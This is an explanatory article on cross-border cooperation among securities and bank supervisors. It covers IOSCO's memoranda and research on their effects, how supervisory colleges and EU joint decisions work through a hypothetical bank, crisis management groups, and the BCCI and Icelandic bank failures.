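Bank secrecy has been a common obstacle, because a signatory must be able to obtain and share bank records despite it. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, reported in an early count that 67 jurisdictions had been accepted and another 43 had gone through verification but still had to remove impediments. IOSCO lists such applicants separately, in Appendix B, if they formally commit to seeking the necessary legal changes. Six regulators were still on that list at the end of 2024.

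A securities regulator must sign IOSCO's memorandum before it can qualify for full membership. By September 2013, 97 of 125 eligible members had signed, according to Markets Media. The total was 130 of 157 at the end of 2024, and IOSCO (2026) gave it as 131 in February. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) names Belize as the latest signatory in May.

Members use the memorandum heavily. IOSCO counted 526 exchanges of information in 2006 and 6,359 in 2024, with about 63,000 since the memorandum began. Silvers attributes 374 of the 3,330 requests in 2016 to France, 360 to the United States and 329 to Britain, so the United States does not dominate the requests.

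A regulator that passes the screening test has shown that it can help, but it may still delay. All the signatories together monitor compliance, and since October 2024 a handbook has set time limits for dealing with members that fail to meet their obligations. A new group sorts the cases and makes the first decisions. The ECB and the DFS, by contrast, have only promised to consult each other. Regulators in Europe need safeguards beyond the multilateral memorandum to send personal data abroad, and 63 IOSCO members had signed a separate arrangement for this by the end of 2024.

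IOSCO has since added a more demanding version, the enhanced memorandum. It was approved in March 2017, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. Signatories can obtain and share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and give guidance on freezing assets.

Fewer regulators have joined the enhanced version. The Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* records that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025. Applications came in so slowly that IOSCO set up a working group to find out why. IOSCO wants all signatories to move to the enhanced version eventually, but the original remains in force for as long as any signatory wishes to use it, so regulators that cannot yet meet the higher standard are not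 shut out.

### Evidence from securities markets

Researchers have used the staggered dates on which regulators joined IOSCO's memorandum to estimate its effects. In *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, Silvers (2018) studied public records of cross-border enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The memorandum appeared to increase the SEC's ability to pursue such cases. In the 2021 article, Silvers reports that cross-border enforcement was about three times as likely once both regulators had joined, after allowing for other factors. This is the most direct evidence that a non-binding text changes what regulators do, though it comes from one unusually active agency.

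Other studies measure how investors respond. *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018) reports that liquidity, the ease of trading shares cheaply, improved by 7 to 13 percent for purely domestic shares. It improved by a further 18 to 25 percent for shares listed outside the company's home country, where a regulator is most likely to need foreign help.

Silvers (2021) studied how much people in one country invest in the shares of another, using data from an annual International Monetary Fund survey for 88 investing countries and 203 recipients between 2001 and 2017. Silvers counted two countries as linked once both of their regulators had signed the memorandum. Singapore signed in 2005 and became linked to Germany that year, then to Denmark in 2006 and Switzerland in 2010, once their regulators had also signed.

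If Swiss holdings of Singaporean shares rise in 2010, the cause could be the new link, a boom in Singapore or a surplus of Swiss savings. A boom would also attract investors from other countries, and surplus Swiss savings would also flow to other countries. Silvers could therefore subtract both influences by comparing each pair of countries with other pairs that include one of them.

Linked pairs had 11% more cross-border investment than the comparison pairs, which Silvers puts at about $1.8 trillion based on average total holdings of $16.8 trillion. About 78% of the effect came in the year the two countries became linked, so a slow background trend is a less likely explanation. However, the comparison is relative, so if Swiss investors sold shares in an unlinked country to buy Singaporean ones, that would count as a gain even though total foreign investment had stayed the same.

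The same study included bilateral memoranda only as a control. Silvers's preferred statistical method associated them with about 9% more investment, while a more traditional method put the figure at about 94%. Silvers draws no conclusions from either estimate, since market forces may prompt regulators to sign bilateral memoranda. IOSCO's memorandum allows a more reliable test because its timing depended more on politics, legal reform and the workload of the verification teams.

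*Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) examined mutual funds' holdings in foreign companies that also list their shares in the United States and so come under the SEC. Foreign investment in these companies rose by $110 billion in relative terms after their home regulators signed a memorandum. The effect was particularly strong in countries whose regulators had no earlier working relationship with the SEC, according to Chicago Booth's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit*. A memorandum therefore seems to matter most between agencies that haven't worked together before.

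Lang and colleagues concluded that funds were moving money between companies in the same country, with no net change in cross-border investment. Silvers, a co-author, later disputed this because their method could not account for changes in a country's economic appeal. The 2021 method does account for them, so it better measures investment between pairs of countries, but it cannot show whether total investment abroad rose worldwide.

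### Evidence from banking

Bank supervisors have no equivalent of IOSCO's memorandum, so researchers have had to collect agreements one by one. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022) did this for 93 countries in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* and found that cooperation generally makes banks more stable. Of the 4,278 pairs of countries in the working-paper version, 522 (about 12%) had an agreement by 2013.

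They then measured how fully agreements covered the foreign subsidiaries of 197 parent banks in each year from 1995 to 2013. A bank scored higher if its home supervisor had agreements with the host supervisors of its larger subsidiaries. They compared each bank's better-covered years with its worse-covered ones, so permanent differences between banks could not explain the result.

Beck and colleagues measured a bank's safety by its Z-score, the sum of its return on assets and its capital ratio divided by the variability of its returns. A bank with a 1% return, capital worth 9% of its assets and returns that typically vary by half a percentage point has a Z-score of 20. Its return would have to fall by 20 times the usual variation to wipe out its capital. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with a 24% higher Z-score, which would raise this bank's score to about 25.

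Countries with sound banks may be more willing to sign agreements. To account for this, Beck and colleagues used the similarity of countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly to predict which pairs would cooperate, and the result held. The method works only if political affinity affects bank safety only through cooperation, but it might also do so in other ways, for example through steadier trade.

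The study also cannot isolate the effect of a memorandum, because its main measure counts any of four arrangements: a memorandum on information and inspections, a supervisory college, a memorandum on crisis management, or a joint supervisor. Colleges were the most common. Beck and colleagues relied on what supervisors had published and treated 880 pairs for which they found nothing as having no agreement. They had no record of what supervisors told each other, so the measure does not distinguish pairs that exchanged warnings every week from those that never spoke after signing.

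The benefit was concentrated among the smaller international banks. This is a serious limitation because the very large banks pose the highest risk to financial stability, as Beck and colleagues point out on VoxEU. They suggested at first that the largest banks might be too complex for supervisors to oversee well, even when the supervisors cooperate.

Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner offer another explanation in a later paper, *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (2025). They examined 268 agreements and found that banks respond by moving business elsewhere, which distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average. If the supervisors in A and B start to cooperate, for example, Tarn has a reason to make its riskier loans through a subsidiary in country D, whose supervisor has no agreement with A. In a summary of the paper, the Centro de Gobierno Corporativo UC, a Chilean research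 centre, connects this to the earlier puzzle, explaining that a group that operates in many countries has more places to put its risks.

An agreement between two supervisors can therefore leave a third worse off. In an earlier version of their paper, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023) concluded that countries need to coordinate the agreements themselves, which they called "cooperating on cooperation".

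## How a supervisory college works

The Basel Committee's 2014 principles describe a supervisory college as a continuing relationship that includes every letter, e-mail and video call between its members. Most of the organised activity still happens around an annual meeting. Outside the European Union, colleges generally make no decisions. The members share what they know about the bank, and each then uses its own legal powers.

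The principles cover seven subjects: a college's objectives, its structure, information-sharing, communication channels, joint work, dealings with the bank, and crisis preparation. The Basel Committee's earlier version, issued in October 2010, had an eighth principle on risks to the financial system as a whole. The Committee dropped this as a separate principle in 2014 because it had never intended colleges to be the main place for coordinating policy on such risks. The principles are non-binding guidance. The current text, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), keeps all seven and adds little beyond hybrid meetings, standard templates and secure digital platforms.

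The Basel Committee has published two reports on how supervisors apply the principles, both titled *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015 and 2017). For the 2015 report, supervisors from the Americas, Europe and Asia gave 13 presentations on colleges that they ran or attended, and the Committee collected data on 68 banking groups in 20 countries. The 2017 report draws on surveys about information-sharing, joint risk assessment and crisis preparation. In both cases, supervisors were describing their own work. The 2017 report also gives many results as "most" or "the majority" without stating how many supervisors replied.

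### Choosing the members

Suppose Tarn now has offices in nine more countries, D to L. The subsidiary in B holds 25% of the group's assets and the branch in C holds 15%. The nine new offices together hold 4%. Eight are branches too small to matter much to their host countries. The ninth, a subsidiary in the small country D, holds only 0.5% of the group's assets but a fifth of all bank deposits in D.

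A's supervisor, as the home supervisor, designs the college and decides who joins. Under the Basel Committee's principles, the supervisor should consider how much each office matters to Tarn, which favours including B and C, and how much Tarn matters to each host country, which favours including D. There is no formula for combining the two considerations. Home supervisors told the Basel Committee that they also looked at where a bank was growing fast, whether they had an information-sharing agreement with the host, and which offices the bank's own managers considered important.

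Under the principles, home supervisors should be open about their criteria for college membership and explain an exclusion if the host supervisor asks. Several shared their criteria by 2015, but the practice was not widespread. In 2017, hosts still needed to understand the conditions for membership better.

A's supervisor could put all twelve authorities in a single college, or it could create a core college of the few supervisors responsible for most of the group's risk and a universal college open to most or all of the hosts. It could also add a regional college, or a temporary group for one type of risk. The 2015 case studies included a college of 38 supervisors with no core college, and a core college with four host jurisdictions and no wider college. Core colleges had between three and ten members. HSBC had a regional college as well as its main one, because the Hong Kong Monetary Authority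 ran a college for the bank's large subsidiary there.

The home supervisor has to choose between a small college whose members talk frankly and a large one that leaves nobody out. The Basel Committee warns that the size of a college can be "inversely proportional to the effective sharing of information". It asks home supervisors to find a balance but does not settle what that balance should be.

Supervisors have good reasons to say less in a large meeting. A host that describes weak management at Tarn's subsidiary to two other supervisors has to trust two authorities and the courts and parliaments they answer to, while telling the full college means trusting eleven. The Basel Committee found that home and host supervisors were more cautious in larger groups, especially if they feared that some members would not honour their confidentiality agreements. Members had broken these agreements,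 though rarely.

Large groups also need more memoranda of understanding, because most memoranda are bilateral. In 2015, practically none covered a whole college outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Tarn's twelve supervisors would need 66 bilateral memoranda to connect every pair. Some colleges fill the gaps with a confidentiality agreement written for that college alone.

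But a small college can miss important information. Tarn's failure would be a national emergency in D, and D's supervisor would have little warning if it were excluded. The home supervisor would lose information too, since a bank that wants to hide a risky loan has reason to book it where the main supervisors are not looking. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner found that banks move business away from countries whose supervisors cooperate, which suggests that this danger is real.

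Having both a core and a universal college reduces the conflict but does not remove it, and it takes more resources. Home supervisors reported that running several groups strained their staff, and some hosts had turned down invitations because attending took too much time and money.

Suppose A's supervisor chooses a core college of the supervisors from A, B and C, and a universal college of all twelve supervisors. It leaves D's supervisor out of the core college but arranges a call with them every three months. The Basel Committee suggests such bilateral contacts when a college leaves out the supervisor of a locally important bank.

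### A year in Tarn's college

The college's main meetings are in June. In the spring, A's supervisor asks the hosts what worries them about Tarn and draws up an agenda. It posts the papers, including its draft assessment of the group's risks and each supervisor's plans for the year, on a secure website. It also keeps a contact list and later records what the members agree to do.

Hosts need the agenda early so that they can send the right people. In the 2015 case studies, supervisors complained that some attendees were too junior to agree on any action and others were too senior to know the details. Many also said that papers did not arrive well in advance. Getting papers out in time is still a problem in Europe. In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) closely monitored six colleges and attended nine of their meetings. The EBA's *Supervisory convergence* (2026) records that members of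 some colleges received documents only shortly before they met.

Tarn's core college meets first. The supervisors of A, B and C each describe the part of the bank they oversee. C's supervisor mentions the branch's loans to a shipping company, and B's supervisor realises that the subsidiary has lent to the same company. The lending isn't alarming for either office, but together the loans are a serious risk to the group.

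A college can easily miss a connection like this. The EBA found that supervisors in college meetings still mostly discussed a bank one entity at a time, and could discuss risks across the group more. Tarn's supervisors would be more likely to notice the overlap if shipping loans were on the agenda.

Tarn's senior managers attend only the middle of the meeting, so the supervisors can talk privately before and after. Almost all the colleges in the 2015 case studies held a session with the bank. These sessions are especially useful to hosts, who usually deal with local managers and may have no other chance to question the people who run the group. The sessions in the case studies varied in quality. Some managers gave the kind of presentation they would give investors, and some hosts kept quiet in front of the bank and raised important concerns with the home supervisor afterwards. Home supervisors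 had begun to improve the sessions by telling managers beforehand what the hosts wanted to know.

The next morning, over breakfast, A's supervisor briefs the universal members on the core meeting. At least one home supervisor reported this practice in 2015. After the briefing, the universal college meets for a broader discussion of Tarn's business and main risks. Most colleges work in a single language, so some members find it harder than others to follow or to object.

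#### Joint work and follow-up

The three core supervisors agree to look further into the shipping loans. They could follow one home supervisor in the case studies, which sent out questions about a bank's internal auditors before a core meeting. The bank's chief auditor gave a presentation and answered questions, and the supervisors then discussed the subject among themselves. Afterwards they received a revised set of questions for the next meeting. Hosts did not have to do extra supervisory work, but those that did could build on what they had heard from head office and each other.

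They might also inspect the loans together. Joint inspections of the largest banks usually involve two authorities, although in one case three countries reviewed a global firm's operations together. Supervisors who share the work keep their own responsibilities. If A's examiners review the branch in C and miss a bad loan, C's supervisor still has to answer for its own supervision.

Secrecy law can hinder cooperation even when every supervisor wants it. To avoid this, some supervisors proposed discussing matters in meetings instead of exchanging formal documents. That may help if the law restricts particular documents, but not if it protects the information itself, as the British ban on disclosure does.

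After the meetings, A's supervisor tells Tarn's managers about the college's main concerns, and the host supervisors take up local problems with local managers. One home supervisor required its bank to correct the problems supervisors had raised and report how it had done so. Banks have often wanted more feedback than they get, partly to learn whether their supervisors agree with each other.

Supervisors tend to share less information between meetings. The Basel Committee found in 2015 that sharing was concentrated in the weeks before and after members met in person, although the principles call for a continuous flow. At least one home supervisor sent hosts a quarterly newsletter. The EBA found examples of good practice in colleges outside the six it monitored closely. Supervisors there told each other about their inspections and invited college members to other meetings with the bank during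 the year.

Meanwhile, Tarn may be answering the same question several times. In 2020 the Institute of International Finance, a trade association for banks, complained that firms were receiving identical or very similar requests from supervisors inside and outside their core colleges (Rismanchi and Iwamoto, *Supervisory coordination during the COVID-19 pandemic*). It suggested that home supervisors formally declare that they do not object to a bank giving hosts information about the whole group directly. This would save work and avoid some of the legal difficulties of passing the information between governments, but hosts would receive the bank's own account of itself without the home supervisor's opinion.

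### Who gets what

The Basel Committee found in 2017 that members of core colleges received the most information, followed by members of regional and EU colleges, and then members of universal colleges. All the colleges discussed how the bank was governed and controlled, and they shared reports on capital, liquidity and financial results to varying degrees. Home supervisors generally discussed their detailed risk assessments in core colleges but did so less in the others.

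Supervisors shared little about pay in any type of college. This is surprising because bonuses can encourage bankers to take excessive risks, and the Committee's list of suggested topics for colleges includes incentive pay.

Tarn's supervisors might therefore receive something like this:

| Information | A, B and C, in the core college | D to L, in the universal college only |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A's detailed assessment and the findings of B and C | An overview of the group's main risks |
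| Governance and controls | Detailed discussion | General discussion |
| Capital and liquidity | Current figures and future plans | Some current figures, but probably not the plans |
| Tarn's strategy | Some confidential plans | A general presentation |
| Inspections and joint work | Timetables, questions and findings | Results that affect the host country |
| Pay practices | Little | Little or nothing |

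Core members receive more information partly because they contribute more. A's supervisor needs detailed information from B and C to understand the group, and much less from a minor branch in K. Many supervisors told the Committee in 2015 that the difference was natural and appropriate. Hosts outside the core often disagreed about how large the difference should be and wanted to know more about what the core discussed.

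Sending the minutes of the core meeting to supervisors who did not attend would help keep them informed, but the minutes may become less detailed because members know more people will read them. A breakfast briefing leaves no document to leak, but those who attend learn only what the home supervisor decides to tell them.

The principles also ask the home supervisor to promptly pass on any result that affects, or may affect, other hosts. Suppose that Tarn's branch in E has lent to the same shipping company. A's supervisor should warn E's supervisor, but it won't realise this unless it knows about the branch's loan. E's supervisor did not hear the core college discuss shipping, so it has no particular reason to mention the loan.

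A universal college can become almost useless if the home supervisor is too cautious about what it shares. In the 2015 study, the supervisor of one of the world's most important banks said it used to share mostly public information with its wider college, even though confidentiality agreements were in place. Several hosts told it that this added very little to what they knew. It then began to share more useful information, and reported that both supervision and trust improved. This is the home supervisor's own account, but the hosts' complaint shows that an agreement doesn't guarantee that hosts will receive confidential information.

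The law explains only some of this caution. In 2017 the Basel Committee described legal constraints, "real or perceived", as a continuing problem. Supervisors generally reported that their countries' laws allowed sharing, but some confidential information still could not go to a college. Delays occurred when a request was unclear or officials were unsure what an agreement covered. An official who is unsure may find it safest to refuse, since withholding information is unlikely to lead to prosecution.

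In the 2017 survey, home and host supervisors both generally gave favourable answers about information-sharing, but hosts were less satisfied. When asked about the amount and type of information, home supervisors more often chose "strongly agree", while hosts more often chose "agree". Hosts wanted more detail about the group as a whole and were unsure how much their own contributions influenced the joint assessment of its risks.

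### Joint decisions in the European Union

EU law makes colleges compulsory for cross-border banking groups and gives them decisions to make. Suppose again that A is in the euro area, so that the ECB is Tarn's home supervisor, and that B is in the EU but outside the ECB's supervision. If the ECB also supervised the subsidiary in B, the two offices would not need a college. This is why the French group BPCE had no formal college in 2015, although it was one of the world's systemically important banks, whose failure would threaten the wider financial system. Wells Fargo, the only other such bank without a college, had none because most of its business was in the United States.

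The EU limits the home supervisor's freedom to choose members. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) requires the ECB to map the whole group and identify the supervisors of its offices. A companion regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025), sets out the procedure. The map shows whether each EU subsidiary holds more than 2% of its country's deposits. For any office that accounts for more than 1% of the group's assets and off-balance-sheet items, the map also shows how important the office is to the group.

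B's supervisor is entitled to be a member. Supervisors outside the EU can only be observers, and only if they meet the equivalence test. The members decide how far observers take part. C's supervisor could therefore be central to the college's work without being a member.

D's supervisor is in an even weaker position if D is outside the EU. The regulation requires the map to show how important a non-EU office is to the group, but the map need not show how important the office is to the host country. D's subsidiary is below the 1% threshold, so the map might not show that it holds a fifth of D's deposits. Most EU colleges invite non-EU supervisors only if the group has a significant presence in their country, so the supervisors of Tarn's minor non-EU branches would probably not be invited.

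#### How the members decide, or fail to

The college's most important decisions concern capital and liquidity. All EU banks must meet common minimum requirements, and supervisors can require more from a bank whose risks the minimum doesn't fully cover. Article 113 of the Capital Requirements Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2013) sets out the procedure for these decisions.

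The ECB first sends B's supervisor a report on the group's risks. The supervisors then have four months to agree on how much capital the group and each of its EU banks need, and on how to handle any serious liquidity problems. Suppose the ECB thinks the subsidiary in B needs extra capital worth 2% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk), while B's supervisor wants 3%.

If they agree on 2.5%, the ECB gives Tarn's parent company the full reasons in writing, and both supervisors must apply the decision. If they cannot agree, B's supervisor can require the ECB to consult the EBA. The supervisors need not follow the EBA's advice at this stage, but they must explain why if they depart from it significantly.

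Before the four months end, either supervisor can also refer the dispute to the EBA for a ruling. Both must then postpone their decisions. The EBA has one month to rule, and the supervisors must comply with any decision it makes.

If nobody refers the dispute in time, the ECB sets the requirement for the group as a whole, and B's supervisor sets the requirement for the subsidiary. Each must consider the other's opinion and give full reasons for its decision, but B's supervisor could still impose its 3%.

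The default gives the host a strong position in the negotiations, because the host can refuse to compromise and still get the figure it wants for its own bank unless the ECB takes the dispute to the EBA. The ECB has similar power over the figure for the group. The supervisors repeat the process every year, and in exceptional circumstances a subsidiary's supervisor can request an earlier update in writing.

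C's supervisor may contribute an assessment of the branch, but it does not sign the joint decision, which covers only entities in the European Economic Area. Some non-EU supervisors have contributed assessments and used the EU's templates. Others, including important hosts, have not taken part, and some found that their definitions and methods did not fit the templates. The Basel Committee concluded in 2015 that joint decisions were probably unrealistic for countries without a common legal framework.

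Members of a college may debate little even when the law requires them to decide together. In 2025, the EBA rated cooperation in the six colleges it assessed as good overall, but members of some colleges settled parts of their joint decisions mainly in writing and spent little time discussing the proposed capital and liquidity figures at the meetings on the group's risks. The home supervisor sometimes provided most of the information and raised most of the challenges, and the EBA wanted host supervisors to take a more active part. The EBA had chosen the six colleges for their variety and partly because it expected to find room for improvement, so other colleges may work better.

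The EU also has separate colleges for anti-money-laundering supervisors. The authority that leads a bank's anti-money-laundering college can join the bank's main college as an observer. The EBA's last report on the anti-money-laundering colleges found that they helped supervisors exchange information and that the system had been stable since December 2023, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *EBA fifth and final report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges* (2025).

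### The crisis management group

A college supervises a bank that is expected to stay in business, while a separate crisis management group plans for the bank's possible failure. The group includes supervisors, central banks, finance ministries, deposit insurers and the resolution authorities that restructure or wind up failing banks. The Financial Stability Board's standards call for such a group for every globally systemically important financial institution.

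If Tarn is important enough to have such a group, the group works mainly on a resolution plan, which sets out what the authorities would do if Tarn could not survive. It may also review Tarn's recovery plan, which covers how the bank would save itself, for example by selling a subsidiary. In some countries the college is responsible for recovery plans, because a bank carrying one out is still in business.

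In the Basel Committee's 2017 survey, home supervisors reported where they discussed 14 crisis-related topics, from contact lists to emergency funding. Crisis management groups were the most common setting for 13 of them, though they tied with core colleges on recovery plans. The exception was the bank's operating structure, for which core colleges were more common. Under the principles, if a bank has no crisis management group, its college should prepare a crisis plan and decide what each authority would do.

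The Basel Committee's principles give the college responsibility for a healthy bank and the crisis management group responsibility for one that may be about to fail. The home supervisor has to judge when Tarn has reached that point, which can be difficult because many banks weaken gradually. If A's supervisor acts early, more people will know that Tarn is in trouble, but if it waits, the authorities will have less time to use their plans.

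Tarn's crisis management group has members from A, B and C. It excludes the authorities in D, though they might have to deal with the failure of a bank that holds a fifth of the country's deposits. Under the principles, the home supervisor should update outside authorities that could be significantly affected and, as far as possible, give them an overview of the plans. Hosts outside the core colleges complained in 2015 that they received little information from crisis management groups. Two years later, most home supervisors that ran both a college and a crisis management group still had no formal procedure for sharing information between them.

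Hosts were also dissatisfied with their own part in crisis preparation. In the 2017 survey, most said they had useful information to offer, but most also rated their input at colleges as "limited contribution" or "no contribution". A sizeable number thought home supervisors had not clearly explained what they wanted from hosts. Home supervisors said they lacked staff, particularly if they had to run both types of group. They were more positive than hosts about the progress colleges had made.

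Hosts gave the lowest ratings to colleges whose home supervisors ran no crisis management groups. Hosts that attended a college once every two years or less also rated it less favourably than those that attended annually. The Basel Committee suggested that irregular attendance might weaken a host's commitment, but hosts might also stay away because they learn too little to justify the journey.

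## When cooperation between bank supervisors failed, and when it held

A home supervisor that discovers serious trouble in its bank has a reason to keep it secret. If it warns the host supervisors, one of them may ring-fence the bank, ordering it to keep money or other assets inside the host country. C's supervisor could, for example, forbid Tarn's branch from sending cash to head office, or make it hold enough assets in C to repay depositors there. Such an order protects people in C, but Tarn may need the same cash to pay its creditors in A. If several hosts issue similar orders, a bank that might have recovered can run out of money.

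### What a warning costs the home country

For simplicity, suppose C is Tarn's only host country. A's supervisor discovers heavy losses while Tarn is trying to raise new capital. If the supervisor says nothing, Tarn has a 30% chance of failing, and a failure would cost A 20 billion and C 30 billion. If it warns C's supervisor, C ring-fences the branch. The chance of failure then rises to 50%, but a failure would cost C only 5 billion.

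| Choice | A's expected loss (billions) | C's expected loss (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 30% × 20 = 6 | 30% × 30 = 9 | 15 |
| Warning | 50% × 20 = 10 | 50% × 5 = 2.5 | 12.5 |

A warning reduces the two countries' combined loss by 2.5 billion but costs country A 4 billion, so a supervisor that answers only to A's parliament and taxpayers will not give one.

Silence can also be better for the two countries combined. If ring-fencing raised the chance of failure above 60%, their combined loss after a warning would be more than 15 billion. So a home supervisor that kept quiet can later argue that it was protecting everyone, and a host will find this hard to disprove.

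C gains 6.5 billion from the warning, so it could pay A between 4 and 6.5 billion for it and leave both countries better off. But they would have to agree on the payment in advance, because C doesn't know there is anything to pay for until A has warned it.

C could also promise not to ring-fence. Suppose its supervisor instead quietly prepares to repay depositors, which cuts C's loss in a failure to 20 billion and leaves the chance of failure at 30%. Each country's expected loss is then 6 billion, and the total of 12 billion is lower than with silence or ring-fencing. A loses nothing by giving a warning on these terms. But once C's supervisor has the warning, it can cut C's expected loss from 6 billion to 2.5 billion by breaking the promise and ring-fencing. A's supervisor can foresee this, and a memorandum that isn't legally binding gives it little reassurance.

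In *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, Holthausen and Rønde formally model this kind of conflict. Each supervisor in the model cares only about its own country's welfare, and the supervisors exchange messages about a multinational bank that may have to close. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the recipient cannot check them. If A's supervisor would describe Tarn as sound whether it was healthy or merely surviving, C's supervisor learns nothing from the description.

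Holthausen and Rønde show that supervisors can achieve the best closure policy for the countries combined only if the countries' interests coincide perfectly. The outcome improves as those interests become closer. The bank can also choose where to invest in order to escape closure. In a later version of the paper, *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision*, they find that the supervisors close some banks that should stay open and leave open some that should close.

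Unlike the supervisors in the model, A's supervisor might accept some harm to A to keep receiving C's reports on other banks. This motive is probably weakest when a large bank is close to failure, because the immediate loss may be far greater than the value of any future report.

*Cross border banking supervision* (D'Hulster, 2011), a World Bank working paper, examined how supervisors' incentives to cooperate change as a bank weakens. If their countries have not agreed beforehand how to handle a failure and share its cost, conflicts between them grow as the bank weakens, and cooperation breaks down. D'Hulster concluded that good practice in supervisory colleges could not solve this. Policymakers would have to review how home and host supervisors divide their tasks, so that each has reason to cooperate whatever the bank's condition.

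### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its two main banking subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran it from London. A Treasury minister told the House of Commons that the Luxembourg company had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman company had 63 in 28 (Hansard, 1992). Other companies in the group ran another 255 offices. The minister called the bank's guiding principle "divide and deceive". For years two audit firms each checked part of the business.

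Luxembourg's bank supervisor was nominally in charge of BCCI, which did 98% of its business outside Luxembourg. The supervisor tried to hand over the job, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 US Senate report on BCCI by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown. In 1985 it suggested that BCCI turn its British business into a British company, so that the Bank of England could become the lead supervisor. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. That December its examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One official wrote afterwards that the Bank was "effectively the prime supervisors of BCCI", but it still didn't take on the role.

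Luxembourg then pressed for a college, which first met in 1988 with supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. Four BCCI officials and three partners from its auditor, Price Waterhouse, also attended. They discussed BCCI's very large loans to a few borrowers, including shareholders in CCAH, the parent company of the American bank First American. BCCI had secretly bought First American using these shareholders as fronts, after they assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI was not involved.

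Lord Justice Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry, found that the supervisors did not examine the loans in detail or ask for a timetable for reducing them. In the spring of 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were paying no interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any particular action.

The supervisors had also considered admitting more countries to the college, perhaps including the United States. Naqvi, a senior BCCI executive, objected that a college of that size would be unmanageable. The Basel Committee later gave a similar warning about large colleges, but Naqvi also wanted a small one because American membership would have let the Federal Reserve hear about the loans.

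#### What the Bank of England told the Federal Reserve

At the end of 1989, a Bank of England official told the Federal Reserve informally that some First American shareholders had borrowed from BCCI, possibly against their shares. The Federal Reserve asked the Bank of England for more information and questioned First American's lawyer, who sent back a letter from BCCI claiming the details were confidential.

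By then the Bank of England was working on a rescue of BCCI in which the government of Abu Dhabi would put in $1.2 billion and guarantee BCCI's losses. Price Waterhouse had told the Bank in early 1990 that there was fraud at BCCI, and in April had reported that some transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank told the Federal Reserve that it had "encountered difficulties in obtaining the necessary information" and would keep investigating.

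According to *The Regulators*, the Bank of England withheld from the Federal Reserve what it knew about $850 million of loans secured on CCAH shares, because it feared a run on BCCI and the collapse of the rescue. The Federal Reserve heard of the loans in November 1990 from the New York district attorney, whose office was investigating BCCI. It sent an examiner to London to read the auditor's report on 10 December and opened a formal investigation on 3 January 1991. Kerry and Brown estimate that the Bank's silence delayed the investigation by about eight months. The Bank began closing BCCI worldwide on 5 July 1991, after Price Waterhouse had reported fraud on a significant scale.

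The Governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, later told a parliamentary committee that a hint of doubt from the Bank "would be the kiss of death to the future of a bank". He was talking about public warnings, but a confidential one could have had a similar effect because, according to the Senate report, the Federal Reserve would have acted at once if it had known the size of the loans.

According to the International Compliance Association's *The BCCI Scandal*, the Bank of England rejected Kerry's conclusions, saying they had "no factual basis". Bingham judged the Bank less harshly than Kerry did. According to the government's summary of his report in Hansard (1992), he found no bad faith, conspiracy or cover-up, but he criticised the Bank for relying on Luxembourg for too long and failing to pursue the leads it had. He concluded that the Bank did not grasp the scale of the fraud until June 1991.

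Both accounts may be partly right, because the Bank could have withheld information about the loans without knowing the extent of the fraud. The dates and the Bank's reply to the Federal Reserve are firmer evidence than the senators' explanation of its motive. But that motive is plausible, since a warning would have endangered the rescue and brought Britain little immediate benefit.

Some of the failures occurred within the US government, whose agencies had no reason to fear ring-fencing, so a conflict between countries cannot explain them. The CIA told the Treasury in 1985 and 1986 that BCCI owned First American, but the Treasury did not tell the Federal Reserve. US tax investigators briefed a Federal Reserve official on the same allegation on 1 February 1989, and a week later the Federal Reserve concluded that there was no evidence of irregular contacts. In 1990 a federal prosecutor in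 Florida refused to give the Federal Reserve a report on the subject.

The Bank of England also agreed to let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi in 1990. After the closure, Abu Dhabi's authorities kept the documents and 18 important witnesses from American investigators. The Bank had allowed the best evidence to leave the country, so it could no longer share that evidence with other supervisors.

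### The Icelandic banks

Iceland's three largest banks failed within days of one another in October 2008. Beck and colleagues list them with Fortis and Dexia among the prominent cross-border failures of the financial crisis. One of them, Landsbanki, had taken savings deposits online under the name Icesave, through branches in Britain and, from May 2008, the Netherlands.

Landsbanki ran Icesave in Britain and the Netherlands through branches, so Iceland's supervisor was responsible for their solvency and Iceland's guarantee scheme provided basic insurance for their depositors. European rules gave the British and Dutch supervisors little power to keep out a branch of a bank that Iceland had licensed. During 2008 the British supervisor pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, which would have needed its own capital. Landsbanki had not done so when the Icelandic authorities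 took control of it on 7 October.

The next day the British government used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets in Britain. It also moved against the British subsidiary of Kaupthing, another of the three banks, and the subsidiary went into administration. Kaupthing itself collapsed on 9 October. Home supervisors fear this sequence, in which a host country acts first and the parent bank fails soon afterwards. But Kaupthing was already in serious trouble, so the order of events does not prove that the British action brought it down.

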